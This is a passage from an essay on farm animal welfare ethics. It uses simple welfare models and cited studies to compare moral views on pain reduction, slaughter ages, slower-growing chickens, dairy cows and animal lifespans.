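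One can't easily say that blindness harms these hens, since they would never have existed with sight. Korsgaard could say that a blind hen can't function well as a hen. Rollin's idea of telos seems to support her, because seeing is part of a hen's nature, but in *The Frankenstein Syndrome* (1995) he argued that changing an animal's telos is not wrong in itself, provided that the new animals are no worse off than the old. He would still have preferred to change the farms.

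Perhaps the repugnance is about the farmer. He has noticed that his sheds make hens miserable, and he responds by looking for hens that will put up with them. That is a serious criticism of him, but it doesn't show that the blind hens are worse off than sighted ones would be in the same shed. A person can think that the farmer should give his hens more room and also that, if he won't, they would be better off blind.

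Adam Shriver's *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (2009) makes a more ambitious proposal, which relies on the distinction between the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness. Researchers had bred mice without certain enzymes that help the brain respond to lasting pain. The mice still reacted to brief painful stimuli, but showed much less sign of being bothered by lasting pain. Shriver argued that if we could breed livestock like this, we ought to replace the animals on factory farms with them. The new animals would still pull away from something sharp, so they might avoid the injuries suffered by animals that can't feel pain.

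Pain is only one of the twelve harms on EFSA's list. A pig that didn't mind pain could still be hungry, frightened, too hot or desperate to build a nest. It might also put its full weight on a broken leg, and a farmer would find it harder to notice that it was ill. If pain is bad because of how it feels, the change has to remove the bad feeling, not just the animal's urge to escape it.

As in the carprofen experiments, researchers could offer altered broilers a choice between plain feed and feed containing the painkiller. If lame birds ate no more of the drugged feed than sound ones, but could still learn to choose feed that helped them in other ways, that would be good evidence that their legs no longer bothered them. Without such a test, breeders might select birds that show less distress but suffer just as much.

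### Whether relief prolongs factory farming

Several commenters worried that making animals suffer less would keep factory farms in business longer. One said that animal charities had avoided research on opioids for this reason, since the drugs would relieve only part of the suffering but might make customers feel that nothing was wrong.

How much this should worry a suffering-minimiser depends on how much a measure relieves. Suppose that factory farming would otherwise end in *T* years, and that a measure removes a fraction *f* of the suffering in each year but delays the end by *D* years. If the number of animals stays the same, total suffering falls as long as

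(1 − *f*)(*T* + *D*) < *T*, which means *D* < *fT* / (1 − *f*).

With *T* at 30 years, a sedative that removed 1% of a pig's lifetime suffering would do more harm than good if it delayed the end by more than about four months. The limit would be 30 years for a measure that removed half the suffering, and 270 years for one that removed 90%. The risk of delay is therefore a much more serious objection to small improvements to the last day than to changes that leave animals hardly suffering at all.

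A measure's effect on farmers' costs matters because it can change how many animals they keep and in what conditions. Replacing CO2 makes each pig slightly more expensive, so it gives farmers no reason to keep more of them. Using blind hens might let farmers fit more birds into a shed and sell cheaper eggs, which could increase the number of hens and make each one's life worse in other ways. Tranquillisers could have similar effects if they made longer journeys or rougher mixing profitable. A law could prevent this by allowing tranquillisers only where conditions met a minimum standard.

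Nobody knows how long factory farming would last without these measures, and a reform may just as easily get people used to the idea that pigs' suffering counts. People can support a reform and still ask for more. The vegan charity Viva!, for example, called the UK's proposed ban on gassing pigs with CO2 a small step forward that did not go far enough (Thorpe 2026, *Pig Gassing*).

Withholding relief for strategic reasons also means leaving today's pigs in pain for the sake of pigs that don't exist yet. A strict minimiser can accept that if it reduces total suffering. Korsgaard can't accept it, because in her view nothing that happens to later pigs makes up for what happens to these ones. Taurek would compare one frightened pig today with one pig in thirty years' time and find no reason to refuse the first pig a sedative.

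## How long farm animals should live

A pig that walks calmly to an effective stunner still dies at about six months old, although pigs can live for ten years or more. Making slaughter gentler doesn't settle how long an animal should live. The total view, the deprivation account and the aim of minimising suffering can all favour gentler slaughter, but they imply very different ages for slaughter.

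### Slaughter ages and lifespans

It is harder to find out how long farm animals could live than when farmers kill them. *The Life Expectancy of Farm Animals*, by the animal welfare charity Four Paws, says that farming textbooks give ideal slaughter ages but not natural lifespans. The campaign group Swissveg got its figures partly by asking sanctuaries. The table combines these with figures from Farm Transparency Project, another campaign group; McMahan; RSPCA Australia's *How are meat chickens farmed in Australia?*; and *Defining the Humane Treatment of Food Animals* by IFT, an organisation of food scientists.

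| Animal | Usual age at slaughter | Possible lifespan | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat chickens | 35 to 47 days | 8 to 10 years | RSPCA Australia, Farm Transparency Project |
| Male chicks of laying breeds | 1 day | Up to 8 years | Farm Transparency Project |
| Laying hens | 1 to 3 years | 8 years, rarely 15 | IFT, Swissveg |
| Pigs | 5 to 6 months | 10 to 21 years | Farm Transparency Project, Swissveg |
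| Beef cattle | 18 months to 3 years | 15 to 35 years | Farm Transparency Project, McMahan |
| Dairy cows | 4 to 5 years | 25 years | IFT, Swissveg |

Farmed Atlantic salmon usually reach slaughter weight at two or three years old, while wild ones can live for more than ten.

Estimates of how long these animals could live are rough. McMahan's figure for cattle is nearly twice Farm Transparency Project's, and animals in sanctuaries may get better care than most. But even on the lowest estimates, a farmed pig lives for about a twentieth of the time it could, and a meat chicken for less than a fiftieth.

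Producers choose these ages because they are profitable. As McMahan says, it is wasteful to keep feeding an animal that has reached full size. Meat chickens now reach that size very quickly. According to *Slower growth, indoor environmental enrichment, or covered veranda access*, their growth increased by more than 400% between 1957 and 2005, while the feed they needed for each kilogram of weight gained fell by half. Farmers keep hens while they lay well, and dairy cows while their milk, health and fertility justify the cost of keeping them. Male chicks of laying breeds do not lay eggs, and they gain weight too slowly to be fattened profitably.

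Browning and Veit cite Kasperbauer and Sandøe, who argue that if living naturally is part of an animal's welfare, so is living for the normal length of time. That would make the gap between the two columns a harm in itself. But a farmer who wanted meat chickens to live for years would need a different breed from the modern ones. In AVMA's *Gaining weight* (2014), the animal welfare scientist Kurt Vogel says that more chickens and turkeys die once they pass certain weights.

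### A farm with room for one animal

An invented example shows how the moral views differ. Suppose a farm has room for one animal, and the farmer replaces it the day it dies. At age *a* years, an animal's welfare is 6 − *a* units per year, so a newborn's life is very good, a three-year-old's is fairly good, and a seven-year-old suffers more than it enjoys. Slaughter causes 2 units of suffering at any age.

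If the farmer kills each animal at age *T*, its welfare averages 6 − *T*/2 a year before slaughter. Over its whole life, including the slaughter, it gets

6*T* − *T*²/2 − 2.

On the total view, what matters is the welfare of all the animals that live on the farm, one after another. Since the place is never empty, the farmer should look for the highest welfare per year:

6 − *T*/2 − 2/*T*.

Waiting longer raises *T*/2, because the animals are older on average, and lowers 2/*T*, because slaughters are less frequent. The product of these two terms is always 1, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. That gives *T*² = 4, so the farmer should kill each animal at age 2. By then its welfare has fallen to 4 units a year, which is also the average over the whole cycle. If he waits any longer, he keeps an animal whose welfare is below the average he would get by replacing it.

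On the deprivation account, killing the animal at 2 deprives it of 4 × 4/2 = 8 units, because its life would have stayed good until it was 6. If the farmer wants the best life for each animal, he should wait until it is 6 to kill it. On McMahan's account, the best age for killing is the same, but the loss from killing the animal at 2 is smaller.

Now suppose someone wants to minimise suffering and has to keep the place filled. To keep the sums simple, count an animal as suffering only when its welfare is below zero. Up to the age of 6, the only suffering is the slaughter, so it is better to spread that over more years. After 6, old age adds (*T* − 6)²/2 units. Suffering per year is then

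[2 + (*T* − 6)²/2] / *T*.

Waiting to slaughter the animal lowers this average as long as its current suffering, *T* − 6 units a year, is below the average. The two are equal when *T*² = 40, at about 6.3 years. The suffering-minimiser therefore lets the animal suffer a little in old age to delay the next slaughter.

| Age at slaughter | Welfare per life | Welfare per year | Suffering per year |
|---|---|---|---|
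| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | **4** | 1 |
| 4 | 14 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | **16** | 2.67 | 0.333 |
| 6.3 | 15.9 | 2.52 | **0.325** |
| 8 | 14 | 1.75 | 0.5 |

The suffering-minimiser would prefer an empty place to an animal kept to any age in the table, because an empty place involves no suffering. The suffering-minimiser has a reason to keep a healthy animal alive only because the farmer insists on refilling its place.

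### Gentler slaughter, shorter lives

Suppose slaughter reduces an animal's welfare by *c* units instead of 2. On the total view, *T*/2 must then equal *c*/*T*, so the best age is √(2*c*). The average welfare at that age is 6 − √(2*c*).

If a sedative reduced the suffering of slaughter from 2 units to half a unit, the ideal lifespan would fall from two years to one, and welfare would rise from 4 units a year to 5. If slaughter caused 8 units of suffering, the farmer should wait until the animal was four years old. If slaughter were completely painless, he should replace each animal as soon as it was born. Many people will think this extreme case of replaceability is enough to show that the total view is wrong.

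A defender could rightly reply that real farms differ from this in several ways. The formula assumes that animals are happiest at birth, whereas many suffer early in life, for instance from hatching, transport, castration or separation from their mothers. Each new animal adds suffering of this kind, so it has the same effect on the best age as a more painful slaughter. If each animal suffered 2.5 units at the start of its life, in addition to 2 at slaughter, the best age would rise from 2 to 3.

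The rate of decline matters even more. If welfare fell by only a quarter of a unit each year, the best age to kill the animal would be 4. If welfare stayed at 6 at every age, then on the total view the farmer should never kill it. The starting level makes no difference to the best age as long as the farm is still worth running. Animals that started at 10 units a year instead of 6 would have much better lives, but the best age to kill them would still be 2.

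The total view's answer also depends on immediate replacement. If no other animal would take this one's place, then on the total view it should live until 6, as on the deprivation account. So someone who holds the total view can't say how long a hen should live without knowing whether and when another will replace her.

The suffering-minimiser's date depends much less on the harm of slaughter. If slaughter causes half a unit of harm, the date falls from 6.3 to about 6.1. On the deprivation account it stays at 6, because every animal goes through slaughter once, whenever it happens.

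### What economists have modelled

Blackorby and Donaldson (1992) built some of the first economic models to include the welfare of farm animals for its own sake, and took into account that most of these animals would not exist if people did not farm them. They concluded that even when using animals for food is morally acceptable, an unregulated market produces too many of them. They also thought farm animals needed "bills of rights", because market incentives alone would not lead producers to treat them well enough.

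Espinosa and Treich (2020), in *Animal welfare*, give a simpler version. A planner chooses the number of animals, *n*, and the amount to spend on each one's conditions, *w*, to maximise

*u*(*n*) − *wn* + *αnv*(*w*).

Here *u*(*n*) is what people gain from eating the animals, *v*(*w*) is each animal's welfare, and *α* is the weight the planner gives animals, from 0 for none to 1 for full equality with people. Giving animals more weight always leads the planner to spend more on each one, but it increases the number of animals only if their lives are worth living.

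In the worked example, the best number of animals per person is about 4.3 when *α* is 0.1. It falls to 2.7 when *α* is 0.37, where the animals' lives are exactly neutral. It then rises to about 10.5 when *α* is 0.9, because the animals now live well enough for the planner to want more of them. Someone who cares more about animals may therefore recommend more farming, which can't happen on the strict suffering-minimising view.

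The model doesn't show whether real animals have lives worth living, so Espinosa and Treich asked people in France about seven ways a chicken might live. None of the 20 experts in animal ethics and fewer than 5% of the 122 students thought life was worth living in any of the three most intensive systems. The 19 experts in farm animals were more positive about most systems. Among 62 animal activists, 16% thought a chicken's life was worth living in the best farming system that ended in slaughter, but 71% did when the chicken died naturally at six, perhaps because they were judging the killing as well as the life. Students who often ate white meat gave more favourable answers than those who rarely did, so these surveys may partly measure what people would like to be true.

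In a later paper, *The Animal-Welfare Levy*, Espinosa and Treich (2024) work out a tax on meat. On the total view, the right tax on each animal is its lifetime welfare with the sign reversed, so a bad life leads to a tax and a good life to a subsidy. Lifetime welfare is the sum of the animal's welfare at each moment from birth to death. In *Monetizing the Externalities of Animal Agriculture*, Kuruc and McFadden (2021) similarly multiply an animal's lifespan by its yearly welfare. They assume that farm animals' lives are worse than not existing, and find that chickens account for most of the harm because each one provides so little meat.

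These models let a planner change how many animals there are or how well they live, but they take the age at slaughter from farming practice. The example of the farm with one place does the opposite. The two can be combined if the government pays the farmer in that example a subsidy equal to each animal's lifetime welfare. He would get 8 units for an animal killed at age 2 and 16 for one killed at age 6. But he would get 4 units a year if he killed each animal at 2 and only 2.67 if he waited until 6, so the subsidy would reward him for killing animals young.

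Espinosa and Treich also consider a view, used by Blackorby and Donaldson, that a new life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds some critical level. In the example, a critical level of 6 units would subtract 6 from the value of adding each animal, just as a slaughter that reduced its welfare by 6 more units would. The best age would then be the square root of 16, or 4 years. If we looked only at these animals and wanted the highest *average* welfare per life, the best age would be 6 years. The two-year answer therefore depends on counting every extra happy life as a full gain, as the total view does.

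### Chickens that grow more slowly

For meat chickens, living longer usually means growing more slowly. Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* compares birds that gain 61 grams a day with birds that gain about 45. The faster-growing birds reach 2.5 kg in 42 days and the slower ones in 57. If every day in the shed were equally bad, the slower-growing birds would be worse off, because they spend 15 more days there.

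Researchers who estimate hours of pain found that some days are worse than others. Fast growth makes birds lame because their bodies become heavy while their legs are still developing. Such problems are rarer and start later in slower-growing birds. Welfare Footprint's *The Better Chicken Commitment* estimates how much pain each bird avoids under a set of welfare standards that includes a slower-growing breed, slaughtered at 56 days. The percentages in the table come from Our World in Data and compare the slower-growing birds with the faster-growing ones.

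| Intensity of pain | Time avoided per bird | Range | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excruciating | 25 seconds | 5 to 45 seconds | 80% less |
| Disabling | 33 hours | 13 to 53 hours | 67% less |
| Hurtful | 79 hours | 99 hours more to 260 hours less | 25% less |
| Annoying | None | Not given | Slightly more |

The evidence that the change reduces disabling pain is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces hurtful pain, which might even increase. Someone who thinks mild pain matters nearly as much as severe pain therefore can't be certain that the change is an improvement. But most people would accept a little more mild discomfort for a bird if it spared the bird 33 hours of disabling pain.

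Espinosa and Treich's tax can be higher for a slower-growing chicken than for a standard one, because the slower-growing bird lives longer. They score a chicken's conditions from 0 to 20, with higher scores for worse conditions. A life that scores above a threshold is not worth living, and they use two possible thresholds, 7 and 10. By their descriptions, a standard French chicken on the farm scores 16 for about 38 days. A slower-growing "certified" chicken, kept in much the same kind of shed, scores 14 for 56 days. With the threshold at 7, the standard bird spends 38 days at 9 points over it, or 342 points in total, and the certified bird spends 56 days at 7 points over it, or 392. After adding transport and slaughter, they calculate a tax of about €73 for the standard chicken and €83 for the certified one. With the threshold at 10, the taxes are almost the same, at €34 for the standard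 chicken and €33 for the certified one.

The disagreement is partly about how to measure a bad day. Espinosa and Treich assume that slower growth makes conditions slightly better throughout a bird's life, whereas the pain estimates are based on when lameness and other problems begin and how severe they get. The pain estimates are the better guide to this change because it mainly affects the birds' legs, not the shed. But they leave out pleasure, so they can't show whether the extra two weeks are good overall. In the levy paper, an organic chicken lives for 81 days, with more space and time outdoors. If the threshold is 10, its welfare on the farm is close to neutral, so another week there would make almost no difference to it.

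Slower growth also means less hunger for the birds' parents. Parents of fast-growing chickens have the same genes for fast growth but have to live long enough to breed, and many would become obese and ill if they ate as much as they wanted. Our World in Data reports that producers therefore restrict their food severely, sometimes feeding them only every other day. A long life isn't always a benefit, since the hungriest birds in the industry are among those that live longest.

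A slower-growing chicken takes about a third longer to produce the same amount of meat, which adds to the cost. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute, every extra dollar spent per kilogram on chicken that meets the European version of these standards saves the birds between 15 and 100 hours of intense pain. *Broiler flocks in production systems with slower-growing breeds and reduced stocking density* reports that supermarkets in the Netherlands now sell only slower-growing chicken. Poultry World's *European ChickenTrack 2025* (2025) describes slow progress on changing breeds elsewhere, even though more than 410 companies have signed up.

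Farmers kill male chicks of laying breeds because they grow slowly. Germany banned the killing of day-old chicks from 2022, and some farms there now raise the males for about ten weeks. On the deprivation account, that is an improvement if the ten weeks are good. If they are bad, the law has replaced a quick death with weeks of suffering and a later death. A suffering-minimiser would prefer identifying and destroying male eggs before the embryo can feel anything, which avoids both the killing of chicks and the risk of ten bad weeks.

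### Older dairy cows and slaughter-free milk

Dairy farmers have more freedom to let animals live longer, because a cow can give milk for many years. A cow that has her first calf at two and another every year gives three years of milk if the farmer kills her at five, and six years if he kills her at eight. To keep one cow in milk at a time for 24 years, he needs eight cows in the first case and four in the second.

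A dairy cow gives milk because she has had a calf, so 24 years of milk mean 24 calves whether the cows die at 5 or at 8. When they live to 8, four fewer calves grow up to replace them and four more go for beef. If the beef calves die at 18 months, the 24 animals live for a total of 64 years when cows die at 5 and 62 when cows die at 8. So keeping cows longer doesn't by itself reduce the number of slaughters or give the animals more life in total. It would do so if the cows calved less often, or if the extra beef from dairy calves led other farmers to breed fewer cattle.

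The better argument for longer-lived cows is that farmers who want them have a reason to look after them, since a cow is unlikely to stay productive until she is 8 if she is lame or often ill. But this helps the cows only if their care actually improves. In Espinosa and Treich's calculations, French dairy cows live for about 8 years, and the levy on their meat is 6 cents per kilogram with the threshold at 10 but more than €54 with the threshold at 7. The difference is so large because a small disagreement about whether an ordinary day is good or bad adds up over eight years.

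A few small dairies sell slaughter-free milk, letting both the cows and their calves live out their lives. The main difficulty is the number of animals. If each animal lives for 20 years and each birth leads to one year of milk, a herd of stable size contains 20 animals for every cow in milk. Most of them are males, young animals or retired cows. If the farmer can keep cows in milk for two years after each birth, the herd contains ten animals for every cow in milk. Even then, someone has to pay for the food and land of the nine that aren't giving milk.

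On the deprivation account, a dairy farm that doesn't slaughter its cattle is the best kind, if the animals are happy. On the total view, whether it is best depends on what else could use the land. If the farm can support only a fixed number of cattle, and cattle are happier when young, it may be better on the total view to slaughter older cattle and replace them, as on the farm with one place. A suffering-minimiser would approve of not slaughtering the cattle but object to the size of the herd, and would prefer people to drink oat milk.

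### Before old age brings illness

Farmers who don't slaughter their animals still have to decide what to do when an old cow is in pain. In the example, an animal's life turns bad at exactly age 6. An animal that dies at 5 misses half a unit of welfare, and one that dies at 7 has half a unit of extra suffering, so the two mistakes are equally bad.

Real illness can be much more sudden. If a disease lowered an animal's welfare to −12 units a year, two months of it would reduce the animal's lifetime welfare by 2 units, four times the loss from dying a year early. Since a farmer can't know exactly when such a disease will start, it could be kinder to kill the animal a little too soon than a little too late. The same reasoning applies to an old dog, and many owners ask a vet to put their dog to sleep before its last and worst days.

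Sparing animals the suffering of old age doesn't justify ordinary slaughter ages. Farmers kill pigs at six months and beef cattle at two or three years, long before old age is a danger. Killing a healthy young pig to spare it from arthritis takes away years of good life to prevent a few bad months, which the farmer could prevent just as well by killing the pig when it became ill. Fast-growing chickens are a harder case, because many are already in pain at six weeks.

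The person who decides when to end an animal's life should not be someone who saves money if it dies. A farmer who pays for an old cow's food has a financial reason to treat slight stiffness as grounds for killing her, while sanctuary staff who have grown fond of her may wait too long. Regular checks by a vet, who can test whether painkillers still help her to walk and eat, are a better guide than any fixed age.
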